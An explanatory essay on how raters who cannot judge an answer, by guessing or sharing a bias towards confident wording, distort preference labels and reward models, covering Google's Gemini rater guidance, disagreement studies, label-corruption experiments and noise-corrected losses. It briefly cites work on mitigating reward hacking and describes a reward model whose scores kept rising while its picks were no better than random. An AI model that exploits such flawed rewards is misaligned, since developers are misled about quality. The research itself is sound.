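Anthropic's 2022 reward model made this sort of mistake when it strongly preferred an explanation of American presidential elections that contained subtle errors to a reply that admitted ignorance and suggested a Google search. Anthropic points out that people wrote this example, whereas the reward model had trained only on text written by models, which may explain the failure. Discarding unsure judgments may not have contributed here, but it can leave a reward model similarly unprepared for a subject.

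Standard tests may not reveal the problem. Anthropic found that reward models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated: the probabilities implied by their scores closely matched how often crowdworkers preferred one reply to another. But the test comparisons had passed the same filter as the training data, so both lacked the pairs with the weakest preferences. A good result on such a test therefore doesn't show how a reward model scores the questions that raters found hardest.

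### Google's rule for Gemini raters

The detailed rules above come from papers published between 2017 and 2024, and the leading laboratories appear to have published nothing comparable for their current models. Anthropic's documents from 2026 confirm that crowd workers still choose preferred answers, but don't describe what happens when a worker can't judge them. Google's rule for people who rate its Gemini chatbot is public only because the news site TechCrunch saw internal guidance in December 2024.

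The raters worked for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi. The new guidance stopped them from skipping prompts outside their expertise and told them to rate the parts they understood. According to Engadget, they also had to add a note saying they lacked knowledge of the subject. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if the prompt involved harmful content that required a special consent form. One contractor objected that the purpose of skipping had been to pass the prompt to someone better qualified.

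In a reply to TechCrunch quoted in Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024), Google spokesperson Shira McNamara said that raters also give feedback on style and format, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms". She said the ratings, in aggregate, help Google measure how well its systems work. Google also told Engadget that the new wording shouldn't necessarily make Gemini less accurate, because raters were to judge only what they understood.

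If Google's description is complete, the ratings were used for evaluation rather than to train a reward model. The rule would still matter, because a company that measures quality with lay judgments may choose the model version that lay people find more convincing.

The note makes Google's rule better than a plain forced choice, at least in principle, because a company that stores it with the rating can later discard the rating, give it less weight or send the prompt to an expert. Without the note, the company couldn't tell that rating from any other. Telling raters to rate only the parts they understand creates a similar problem. A lay rater might understand only the layout of an answer about drug interactions. That judgment is useful in a separate score for formatting, but in a single overall score it would count as a rating of the whole answer. It isn't publicly known how Google stored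 the ratings or what it did with the notes.

Raters were already judging subjects outside their expertise before the change. OSnews' *Google's AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they're overworked* quotes an earlier Bloomberg report based on interviews with six Google contract workers. Workers without specific expertise assessed answers about medication doses and state laws, and some tasks had deadlines as short as three minutes. So the option to skip did not guarantee that a qualified person judged every answer.

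Later reporting has focused on working conditions. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, May 2025) reported that GlobalLogic had about 1,400 raters working for Google, after hundreds of layoffs earlier that year. Generalists started at $16 an hour, while "super raters", who usually had a master's or doctoral degree, earned $20 or more for the same kind of work. Some GlobalLogic raters were therefore highly educated, but a degree helps with a drug question only if it is in a relevant subject.

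GlobalLogic had also banned the use of its social channels during working hours and forbidden content moderators from asking each other too many questions, while expecting them to be 97% accurate. Moderators do a different job from people who rate chatbot answers, but asking a colleague is one of the few alternatives an unsure rater has to guessing.

Google may come to rely less on these raters. Business Standard (2025), citing a WIRED report on further layoffs, reports that internal documents suggest GlobalLogic is using its raters to train an AI system that could replace them. If that system learns from the ratings without the accompanying notes, it won't be able to distinguish guesses from informed judgments.

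## Does disagreement show ignorance or a difference of taste?

Raters may split because they don't understand a subject or because they have different tastes, such as in how long an answer should be. Raters who know nothing about a subject can also agree, if they all find the same wrong answer convincing. So if a company can't tell which individual ratings are guesses, and sees that raters often split on drug interactions and seldom on cooking, it can't conclude from the votes alone that they don't understand drug interactions.

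### What raters disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of split votes in two datasets made up mainly of requests from real users. In MultiPref, four raters compared the two answers in each of about 10,000 pairs. They could call a tie or rate one answer slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5, across about 12,000 pairs. The researchers counted a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger difference as significant. They also restored the pairs that Nvidia had excluded for strong disagreement.

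They counted preferences as diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better, unless every rater had only a slight preference or none. By this definition, preferences diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. On 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one rater who significantly preferred it.

The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of them then assigned causes to another 50 pairs from each dataset to see whether they agreed with one another.

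| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% | 356 words or 53 on whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift |
| Format | 20% | 32% | A numbered list or headings for comparing two styles of hot pot |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% | "Pretend you are a postgresql server": describe the server or act as one |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" |
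| Complexity | 10% | 10% | A more or less technical account of Schrödinger's cat |
| Safety | 16% | 0% | Rejecting physical discipline for pets or listing acceptable kinds |
| Capabilities | 4% | 4% | Declining a garbled sum or trying to interpret it |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% | Helping to design a game about overthrowing the US government, or not |
| Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% | Two ways of challenging a prejudiced question |
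| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% | Suggesting a method for finding prime numbers to solve a different problem |

The percentages add up to about 160% for each dataset because a disagreement can have several causes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from raters' individual preferences rather than their errors, and that factors such as length, complexity and unclear requests influenced more than 75% of the disagreements.

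This is good evidence that not every split vote is a mistake, but weaker evidence about how often raters lack knowledge. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the answers instead of asking the raters. They also agreed only moderately with one another, scoring just under 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The samples were small, so the error figures of 14% and 24% could each be off by roughly 7 to 12 percentage points.

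The category of errors covers faults in the answers, not whether raters noticed them. A rater may have missed an error, or seen it and considered it minor. The researchers could also have missed errors. Anyone can see that one answer is seven times as long as another, but it takes some mathematics to notice that an answer recommends the wrong algorithm.

Disagreement caused by ignorance can even look like a difference of taste. Suppose two lay raters can't judge the answers about drug interactions from the first section. One picks the longer answer because it seems thorough, and the other picks the shorter one because it sounds confident. A researcher reading the pair might reasonably attribute the disagreement to different preferences about length, although neither rater would have cared much about length if they had known that one answer was dangerous.

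Most of the requests were also everyday ones, which a typical rater can judge. In medicine or tax law, more answers would contain errors that only some raters could see, so errors would probably account for a larger share of disagreements. Whoever classified the causes of disagreement would need expertise too. The total number of disagreements might rise, or it might fall because lay raters who all trust confident wording will often agree.

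### Four cases behind the same votes

In the drug example, the same vote counts can arise in very different ways. Answer A is again correct but hedged, and answer B is wrong but confident.

| | Raters mostly agree | Raters split |
|---|---|---|
| Informed raters | Ten pharmacists choose A over B by 9 to 1 | Ten pharmacists divide 6 to 4 between two correct answers, one short and one detailed |
| Uninformed raters | Ten lay raters choose B over A by 9 to 1 | Ten lay raters guess between A and B and divide 6 to 4 |

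Both 6–4 splits give a reward gap of ln(6/4), or about 0.4. A small gap is right for the pharmacists' split, because both answers are correct and people differ in how much detail they want, but wrong for the lay raters' split, because one answer could hurt someone. Both 9–1 votes give a gap of about 2.2, but most of the pharmacists preferred the correct answer, while most of the lay raters preferred the dangerous one.

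Collecting more votes doesn't show whether raters disagree because they are guessing or because their tastes differ. A 600 to 400 split among 1,000 lay raters would only give a more precise estimate of how lay raters vote. A reward model that predicts a spread of opinion instead of a single score has the same limitation if it learns only from votes, because guesses and tastes can produce the same spread.

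A filter that removes split votes can therefore do harm by discarding the pharmacists' real difference of opinion about detail and keeping the lay raters' near-unanimous choice of B. Sending only split votes to an expert would catch the guesses but still miss errors that most raters share.

Most raters, or even all of them, can agree on a wrong answer. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) describes crowdworkers who checked texts for factual consistency. Of the texts they unanimously called consistent, 37.9% were inconsistent according to both the original and the corrected labels. The paper attributes these errors to a lack of attention rather than a lack of expertise.

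When a group includes both experts and lay raters, the few who disagree with the majority may be the only ones who know the answer. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on rater disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) warn that majority voting is risky on complex tasks because experts may be outnumbered. For example, two pharmacists who chose A would be outvoted by eight lay raters who chose B, even if A were correct. Methods that estimate each rater's reliability from agreement with the others can make the same mistake by treating the pharmacists as unreliable.

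### Experts disagree too

If raters disagreed only out of ignorance, experts would agree with one another. Nakamura and colleagues, who compared crowdworkers with trained researchers, also recruited five political scientists with doctorates in relevant fields. Two classified texts on climate security and three classified texts on fiscal policy. Each group judged 20 texts, half chosen because 13 language models mostly agreed about them and half because the models were divided.

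| Raters | Agreement on texts where models agreed | Agreement on texts that divided models |
|---|---|---|
| Subject experts | 93% | 60% |
| Trained researchers | 93% | 60% |
| Crowdworkers | 60% | 66% |

Each text needed only a yes or no, so tossing a coin would give 50% agreement. The experts' knowledge didn't settle the contested texts, which suggests that the texts or the instructions were ambiguous.

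The crowdworkers disagreed about as often on texts that experts found clear as on texts that divided experts, so their votes alone would not have shown which texts were ambiguous. Across all 14 tasks in the study, though, their split votes gave some information about difficulty. The comparison with experts used only five people and 40 texts, and the task was to classify texts rather than to choose between answers.

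Physicians also disagree about chatbots' answers. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether an answer to a health question met a particular criterion, such as seeking more context from the user. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, and nearly all cases had only two judges.

Physicians disagreed more often when information was missing. They disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the question lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% of cases without any such uncertainty. The rate was almost as low, at 13.4%, when the only uncertainty was in medicine itself. Physicians may agree that a medical question is open, and so agree about what a good answer should say. But when the user has left something out, each physician may fill the gap differently. In the drug example, one pharmacist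 might assume a low dose and another a high one.

These categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The physicians' specialties also explained little, though Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer each specialty from the cases the physician judged, so they could have missed an effect. Differences in strictness between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. Most of the disagreement depended on the particular case, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify.

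In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot answers about mental health. Their reliability scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers describe this as principled disagreement about what a good answer is, not random noise. But each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so the study couldn't measure how often each would contradict their own ratings.

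### Finding out why raters split

A quick first step is to ask whether a question has one correct answer. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) had three people sort 150 pairs from six preference datasets this way. The three judged that 44 prompts had a single correct answer and 106 allowed several. Raters who disagree on a prompt with a single correct answer may differ only about wording, but checking whether they knew the answer is worthwhile.

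A company can also ask raters about correctness separately. For *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) collected judgments on answers to questions about images. For general questions, three raters said whether each answer was correct and then which was better. Pairs in which the majority judged only one answer correct went into a test of correctness, and pairs in which both were correct or both incorrect went into a test of preference. Two pharmacists who agreed that both answers were correct but chose different ones would clearly be expressing a preference.

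Better instructions reduced disagreement about correctness. Some raters in the pilot had objected to ambiguous details, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. After the researchers told raters to concentrate on major errors and omissions, the rate of unanimous verdicts rose from 61% to 75%. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified the instructions for one political task, agreement among the trained researchers also rose, from about 0.27 to 0.64, where 0 is chance. Unclear instructions can therefore cause disagreement that reflects neither ignorance nor a difference of taste.

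Asking raters whether an answer is correct doesn't give them the knowledge to judge it. The form in *Multimodal RewardBench* accepted only yes or no, so a lay rater would have had to guess about the drugs. Zhang and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that people's judgments of an answer's correctness almost perfectly match their judgments of its overall quality. This may be because correctness largely determines quality, or because raters base both judgments on the same general impression.

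Written reasons reveal more about what a rater considered. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked four people trained in linguistics to label 500 pairs of statements by whether one statement made the other true, made it false, or left it open, and to write a sentence justifying each label. At least a month later, the same four people saw everyone's labels and reasons without names, including their own, and judged whether each reason made sense. The researchers counted a label as an error if the people who had given it no longer accepted any of their reasons for it.

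One text said that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each. A rater first decided that this contradicted a price of up to $5, but later rejected that reasoning because the text gives only the lowest price. Raters found at least one such error of their own in 37.6% of the 500 items. Agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers removed the labels that raters had withdrawn, and to 0.69 when they kept only labels with reasons that most of the other raters accepted. Some increase was inevitable, because removing rejected labels removes disagreements. But many items still had more than one acceptable label after this filtering.

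The reasons also helped to find errors that votes missed. When the researchers ranked labels by how few approvals they had received from the other raters, 47 of the 100 most suspect labels were errors. When they ranked labels by the votes of 100 crowdworkers instead, 35 of the top 100 were errors. A random 100 labels would have included about 15.

Asking raters for their reasons can also reveal differences when they all choose the same answer. In about 13% of the items in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), a study of natural language inference, people gave the same label for very different reasons. If one rater prefers answer A because it warns of a drug interaction and another because it sounds polite, only the first has given evidence that the answer is correct.

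This method works best when raters can see all the information they need. A lay rater who reread the drug answers a month later would still not know about the interaction, and might stand by the wrong choice. The rater's reason could still be useful. If it was "B is clearer and more direct", the company would know that the rater had judged the wording, and that it shouldn't count the vote as evidence about the drugs.

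Asking raters to judge the same pair twice can expose guesses, but not mistakes they make every time. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which raters contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Experts can be inconsistent too. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with borderline abnormalities repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. A qualified rater may therefore change an answer because the case is hard.

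A company needs outside information, such as a reliable source or an expert's judgment, to detect a mistake that all the lay raters share. If experts agree on a pair of answers that divided lay raters, the lay raters probably lacked knowledge. If the experts disagree too, their reasons may show whether they differ in taste, made different assumptions, or found the question hard.

Yasunaga and colleagues offered $250 an hour to specialists in mathematics and in each of 30 academic subjects. The specialists checked answers that had reached the correct result and found flawed reasoning in about 40% of them, which an answer key would have missed. At that price, a company would probably have experts judge only a sample of its pairs. The sample should include pairs on which the lay raters were unanimous, because checking only split votes would miss the mistakes that all the raters share.

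## What does random guessing do to the learned reward?

A rater who can't judge two answers but has to choose one may pick at random. Random picks favour neither answer, so with enough labels the better answer still ends up with the higher reward. But random picks also shrink the gap between the two rewards, most of all on the subjects that raters know least about.

### How guesses shrink the gap

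Take the drug example again, in which answer A is correct and answer B is wrong. Let p be the share of informed raters who prefer A, and k the share of raters who guess. Half the guessers pick A, so the share of all labels that favour A is

q = (1 − k) · p + k/2

The Bradley-Terry model fits this mixture, so the learned reward gap is ln(q / (1 − q)). Suppose nine in ten informed raters prefer A. For different shares of guessers, the table shows the reward gap, the factor by which the best policy multiplies its odds of giving A (with a penalty strength β of 1), and the number of labels needed for the majority to favour A with about 95% probability.

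| Raters who guess | Labels for A | Reward gap | Factor for the policy's odds | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 2.20 | 9 | 3 |
| 50% | 70% | 0.85 | 2.3 | 15 |
| 80% | 58% | 0.32 | 1.4 | About 100 |
| 90% | 54% | 0.16 | 1.2 | About 420 |

*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves the same relationship for flipped (reversed) labels. A guess matches the informed choice half the time, so guessing on 80% of the labels has the same effect as flipping 40% of them at random.

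Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula shows why the order of the answers survives:

q − 1/2 = (1 − k) · (p − 1/2)

If a fraction k of raters guess at random, A's lead over an even split is the informed raters' lead multiplied by 1 − k, so it stays positive unless everyone guesses. But the number of labels needed to detect a small lead grows with the inverse square of the lead, so going from 80% guessing to 90% halves the lead and roughly quadruples the number of labels needed.

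These labels can be spread across similar pairs, because a reward model generalizes between them. That helps more on common subjects, where thousands of pairs may illustrate the same point, than on an obscure drug interaction that appears once in the dataset with one label.

Guessing also limits how large the gap can get. If every informed rater preferred A and nobody guessed, the best-fitting gap would have no upper limit. With 80% guessing, it can't exceed 0.41. An error that all pharmacists would reject then lowers an answer's reward barely more than one that nine in ten would reject, for which the gap is 0.32.

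If raters guessed equally often about everything, a company could offset much of this by weakening the penalty that holds the policy near its starting point. With half the raters guessing, lowering β from 1 to about 0.39 would restore the original factor of 9. This doesn't work when raters guess only about some things.

### Why uneven guessing can reverse the order

Most people can judge whether a medical answer is well written, even if they can't judge whether it is correct. Suppose 90% of informed raters prefer the correct answer when two answers are equally well written, which gives a reward gap of 2.2. When two answers are equally correct, 75% prefer the better-written one, which gives a gap of 1.1. If the reward is the sum of these two parts, a correct but clumsy answer scores 1.1 higher than a wrong but well-written one.

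If 80% of raters guess about correctness but all of them can still judge style, the reward for correctness falls to 0.32 and the reward for style stays at 1.1. The wrong, well-written answer then scores about 0.8 higher than the correct, clumsy one. The wrong answer scores higher whenever more than 37.5% of raters guess about correctness.

No rater in this example prefers wrong answers. The reversal happens because the reward model learns about correctness and style from different pairs and then combines them in a single score. If raters compared the clumsy correct answer with the well-written wrong one, and those who couldn't judge the medicine guessed at random, the correct answer would still be chosen slightly more often. In practice, those raters would probably choose the better-written answer, which is a shared error rather than a random one.

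When raters guess on only some subjects, the policy also improves less on those subjects. If raters understand cooking but 80% of them guess about medicine, training multiplies the policy's odds of giving the better answer by 9 on a cooking question and by 1.4 on an equally clear medical question.

### What happens when researchers corrupt the labels

Several groups have tested the effect of bad labels by deliberately corrupting a dataset, training a model on it and measuring how often the model picks the better answer in uncorrupted pairs. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports such a test for direct preference optimization (DPO), using HH-RLHF, the public dataset of comparisons that Anthropic collected for its 2022 assistant.

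Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) imitated real guesses more closely in *Beyond Binary Preferences*. Their training data rated preferences on a seven-level scale, from strongly against an answer to strongly for it, and they replaced some labels with levels drawn at random. The share they replaced therefore corresponds directly to k, whereas a flip rate must be doubled to get k. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models.

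Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, instead made the flips depend on features of the answers, such as their length.

| Study | Model and training data | Original labels | Moderate corruption | Heavy corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning Where It Matters* | Pythia-2.8B, HH-RLHF | 63.3% | 62.9% (20% flipped at random) | 57.0% (40% flipped at random) |
| Afsharrad and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, HelpSteer2 | 84.3% | 75.7% (50% replaced at random) | 72.2% (75% replaced at random) |
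| Xu and colleagues | Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 68.2% | 58.6% (20% flipped by features) | 51.9% (40% flipped by features) |
| Xu and colleagues | Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | 98.9% | 83.5% (20% flipped by features) | 58.6% (40% flipped by features) |

Random corruption does surprisingly little harm to accuracy. Flipping 40% of the labels is like having 80% of raters guess, yet Pythia-2.8B's accuracy stayed about half as far above chance as it had been. The model that Afsharrad and colleagues trained fell to 53.2%, close to chance, only when they randomised every label. Flips that follow a pattern seem to do more damage, although the results can't be compared directly because the models and datasets differ.

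Performance fell by almost four points, to 80.4%, when 25% of the labels were random, although Afsharrad and colleagues describe it as matching the original. Smaller differences between their runs may be chance, since accuracy on reasoning questions was higher with three-quarters of the labels randomised (72.4%) than with half (61.9%).

Even moving every label up or down by one level left accuracy at 84.6%, because a shift that small rarely changes which answer wins. Raters who misjudge how much better an answer is therefore do far less harm than raters who guess which one is better. The model had an advantage in this test because its loss function learned the boundaries between levels from the data.

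A reward model can stay almost as accurate while the gap between the rewards it gives to preferred and rejected answers shrinks. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained two reward models on HH-RLHF with up to half of the labels flipped. Flipping 10% lowered the accuracy of the smaller model, DeBERTa, by less than one percentage point. But its average reward gap had halved by the time 16% of the labels were flipped. The larger model, Gemma-2-2B, reached that point when about 33% were flipped. The formula implies that any gap should halve by the time 25% are flipped at the latest, so Gemma held up better than expected. The formula describes the best fit to unlimited labels, and a model trained for a limited time on one label per pair can depart from it.

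To test how this affects the answers users would get, Wu had another model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used each reward model to pick the best. The reward model trained on unflipped labels then scored the picks. When half the labels were flipped, the picks were no better than random ones. Yet the scores from the reward model trained on those labels kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, which would have looked like steady improvement to a developer who saw only those scores. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a 10% increase in flipped labels can lower a policy's win rate against another model by 30%.

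A reward model trained on pure noise still favors some kinds of answers. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between reward and length was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.39 with half of them flipped. So when labels carry no information about which drug answer is right, the model may still reward the longer one.

Wu also flipped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps (the hard pairs) and, separately, on the 30% with the largest (the easy pairs). Flipping the hard pairs changed DeBERTa's preferred answer on 40% of pairs, while flipping the easy ones changed it on 23%. Raters presumably guess most on hard pairs, so experiments that spread corruption evenly over a dataset may understate the harm. But guessing would reverse only about half of the labels on those pairs, whereas Wu reversed them all.

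### How noisy are public datasets?

Published estimates of the share of wrong labels vary widely. Wang and colleagues give 20% to 40% as the usual range. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share in five datasets with Cleanlab, an open-source tool that flags labels conflicting with a trained model's predictions.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Flagged by Cleanlab |
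|---|---|---|
| SHP | People | 47.8% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 6.1% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |

The two highest figures probably reflect the method more than the raters. A model that couldn't predict the labels at all would disagree with about half of them. Pan and colleagues also score answers one at a time instead of in pairs. They count 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, exactly twice the 160,800 comparisons in its training set, so they appear to have treated each answer as a separate example. A poor answer can be the right choice if the other one is worse, but a model that sees only the poor answer can't compare the two and may flag its label as an error.

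In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) compared HH-RLHF's labels with the choices of eight highly ranked reward models. On 7.1% of pairs, none of the models' choices matched the label, and on another 18.7%, only one to three did. Together, these pairs make up just over a quarter of the dataset, but they account for 39% of the comparisons about harmlessness and only 21% of those about helpfulness.

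Some of these labels are plainly wrong. One user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the original rater preferred a reply that suggested asking the dog over one that suggested a bed and toys. Yeh and colleagues had three people re-examine 40 pairs from each of four groups, sorted by how many of eight reward models agreed with the label. Among the pairs whose label was rejected by all eight models and at least two of the three people, the researchers judged 64% to be clearly mislabelled. The rest involved matters of taste, different standards, or two bad answers. Even if 64% of all labels that the eight models rejected were clear mistakes, these would make up less than 5% of the dataset.

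Estimates for a single dataset can differ several-fold depending on the method. Cleanlab flagged 6.1% of UltraFeedback's samples, while *PLC-DPO* (2026) reports that an independent reward model disagreed with 22.9% of its labels. Either method could miss even a large error. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. People found it by reading the data, months after the dataset's release.

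Another way to estimate raters' error rate is to have people judge the pairs again. In a separate experiment by Wu, 50 participants agreed with HH-RLHF's labels 56% of the time, while the dataset's own researchers and raters agreed with each other 63% of the time. If every pair had one right answer and people erred independently and equally often, 63% agreement would mean that each person was wrong about 25% of the time, and 56% would mean about 33%. But many of the pairs don't have one right answer, so this calculation counts some differences of taste as errors.

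Disagreement with a reward model is even weaker evidence, because reward models also learn from people's preferences. If all eight models had learned from lay raters to score confident medical advice highly, they would disagree with a pharmacist's correct label and agree with a lay rater's wrong one. Adding more models with similar training would not help. None of these estimates shows how many raters were guessing, and a dataset's average is a poor guide to a subject that makes up 1% of it.

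### Building one error rate into the loss

A developer who knew how often raters guessed could calculate the informed preference from the votes. But the guessing rate can't be determined from the votes alone. If 70% of labels favour A, half the raters may be guessing while the rest prefer A by nine to one, or nobody may be guessing and 30% may sincerely prefer B.

The simplest repair is to assume an error rate. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017, when they assumed a 10% chance that a rater responded at random. If ε is the assumed chance that a label is flipped, the loss uses

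(1 − ε) · P(A over B) + ε · P(B over A)

as the predicted chance of a label for A. A 10% chance of a random response corresponds to an ε of 0.05. The loss that Wang and colleagues derive is the same apart from a constant, and they report that it outperforms competing methods.

This loss makes the model less sensitive to labels that strongly contradict what it has learned. If the current gap is 5 in favour of B and a new label favours A, the standard loss gives a gradient of magnitude 0.99 towards A. With an ε of 0.2, the magnitude is only 0.02. This helps if the model is right, because the label is then probably an error, but it also preserves the model's mistakes. For example, a pharmacist's label would have almost no effect on a model that had learned from lay raters to prefer the dangerous answer.

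Wang and colleagues prove that setting the error rate too high is safe, but they assume that every informed rater would prefer the same answer. That might be true of the drug question, but not of matters of taste. If informed raters prefer A to B by nine to one and nobody guesses, a model that assumes 10% of labels are flipped will treat every vote for B as an error, and the best-fitting reward gap between A and B will grow without limit.

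Noise-corrected DPO, also called robust DPO, changes the loss in a different way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula as

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) · loss(label as given) − ε · loss(label reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

When half the raters guess, ε is 0.25. Each vote for A counts as 1.5 votes for A and minus half a vote for B, and each vote for B counts as the reverse. If 70% of the votes favour A, the corrected share is 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.9, which matches the share of informed raters who prefer A.

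The correction is right on average but magnifies chance variation. If 80% of raters guess and 58 out of 100 labels favour A, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points. The corrected share is again 90%, but its margin of error is about 48 points. When ε is 0.5, the labels contain no information and the formula divides by zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests ε values from 0.05 to 0.2 for most real data, which would cover guessing by 10% to 40% of raters.

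Xu and colleagues found that noise-corrected DPO helped Pythia-1B at moderate flip rates and hurt it at high ones. With 20% of UltraFeedback's labels flipped, the model reached 61.7% accuracy, compared with 58.6% under ordinary DPO. With 40% flipped, its accuracy fell to 47.7%, below both ordinary DPO and chance. This was a hard test for the method, which assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong, because these flips depended on features of the answers.

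The same assumption is a problem when raters guess more often on some kinds of pair than on others. In the example of medical answers, 80% of raters guess about correctness and nobody guesses about style. If the data contain equal numbers of both kinds of pair, the average share of guesses is 40%. Correcting every pair at that rate raises the gap for correctness from 0.32 to 0.55 and the gap for style from 1.1 to 2.4. Style then counts for 4.4 times as much as correctness, up from 3.4 times before the correction, even though the developer got the average share of guesses right.

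### Estimating an error rate for each example

Xu and colleagues therefore let the error rate vary between pairs of answers. Their method predicts the chance that a label is flipped from the lengths of the two answers, how predictable their wording is to the model, and the rewards the model currently gives them. Training alternates between updating this prediction and updating the policy. With 40% of UltraFeedback's labels flipped, Pythia-1B reached 70.8% accuracy with this method and 51.9% with ordinary DPO. Llama-3.1-8B reached 78.9% with this method and 65.0% with ordinary DPO.

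These tests suited the method because the researchers had generated the flips from the same kinds of features it uses. The test without added flips is more relevant to real errors, and in it accuracy rose from 68.2% to 73.1%, but the policy's answers won about as often as before. The method assumes that measurable features of a pair reveal how likely a label is to be wrong. Length might help predict errors if long answers tire raters, but it doesn't show whether a rater knows pharmacology. When the predicted chance of an error exceeds 50%, the method trains towards the opposite of the label, so a bad prediction can turn a correct label into a wrong one.

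Individual errors are difficult to identify even when labels are flipped artificially. *PLC-DPO* also estimates the probability of error for each pair. In a test with 20% of labels flipped, it gave a randomly chosen flipped pair a higher estimate than a randomly chosen untouched pair 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random estimates.

Other methods avoid correcting individual labels. Pan and colleagues drop examples whose labels clash with those of similar examples, which they acknowledge can fail when errors follow a consistent pattern. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) limits how many features of an answer can influence its reward, assuming that a few meaningful features explain most preferences. With 40% label noise, the Gemma-2B version of this method improved on a standard reward model by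 up to 16.7%. In a test where the worse answers were deliberately longer, the method reduced the correlation between length and reward from 0.49 to 0.12.

The most direct way to find out how often raters are wrong is to check some of their labels. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a developer has a small set of correct labels. The researchers set aside 5% of the training data as this clean set and corrupted the rest, with a chance of error that varied between answers. A small network then estimated, for each answer, the chance that a rater would mark it as bad if it was good and the chance that a rater would mark it as good if it was bad. They trained the network so that the corrected labels resembled the clean labels on similar answers, then used these error rates in a loss much like that of noise-corrected DPO.

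On HelpSteer, the reward from ordinary training predicted the uncorrupted labels worse than always guessing the average would. It scored −0.187 on a scale where 0 matches that guess and 1 is perfect. Correcting with a single error rate raised the score to 0.100, and estimating a rate for each answer raised it to 0.343. The improvement on UltraFeedback was smaller, from 0.383 to 0.483. Policies trained with the corrected rewards also refused harmful requests more reliably than those trained with ordinary ones.

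The method needs clean labels that cover the same kinds of answers as the rest of the data, because it can't use checked labels about cooking to learn how often raters misjudge drug interactions. It also assumes that the two error rates for an answer add up to less than 1, which roughly means that a label is more likely to be right than wrong. It scores answers one at a time, as does the other study by Pan and colleagues, and they list preference pairs as future work.

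The experiment also made clean labels easy to get, because they were the dataset's original labels, which the researchers had left uncorrupted. Any mistakes by the original raters remained in both the clean set and the test. For 1,000 questions about drug interactions, a 5% clean set would require pharmacists to check 50 questions. If lay raters checked them instead, the method would treat their judgments as true and change everyone else's labels to match.

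## What if raters who cannot check all lean the same way?

Random guesses narrow the gap between two answers' rewards, but the better answer still gets the higher one. Raters who can't check an answer don't always guess at random, though. If most of them lean towards the same wrong answer, for example because its assertive wording convinces them, that answer can end up with the higher reward, and collecting more labels won't change this.

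Suppose 30% of raters know whether the two drugs interact, and they pick the correct answer, A, 95% of the time. The other 70% don't know, and 65% of them pick the confident wrong answer, B. The share of votes for A is then

0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.35 = 0.53

and the best-fitting reward gap is ln(0.53/0.47), or 0.12. If 75% of the uninformed raters pick B, A's share falls to 46% and the gap becomes −0.16. The wrong answer now has the higher reward, even though nearly everyone who understood the question rejected it.

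| Uninformed raters who pick B | Votes for A | Reward gap in favour of A | Factor for the policy's odds of giving A (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (random guessing) | 63.5% | 0.55 | 1.74 |
| 65% | 53% | 0.12 | 1.13 |
| 75% | 46% | −0.16 | 0.85 |
| 90% | 35.5% | −0.60 | 0.55 |

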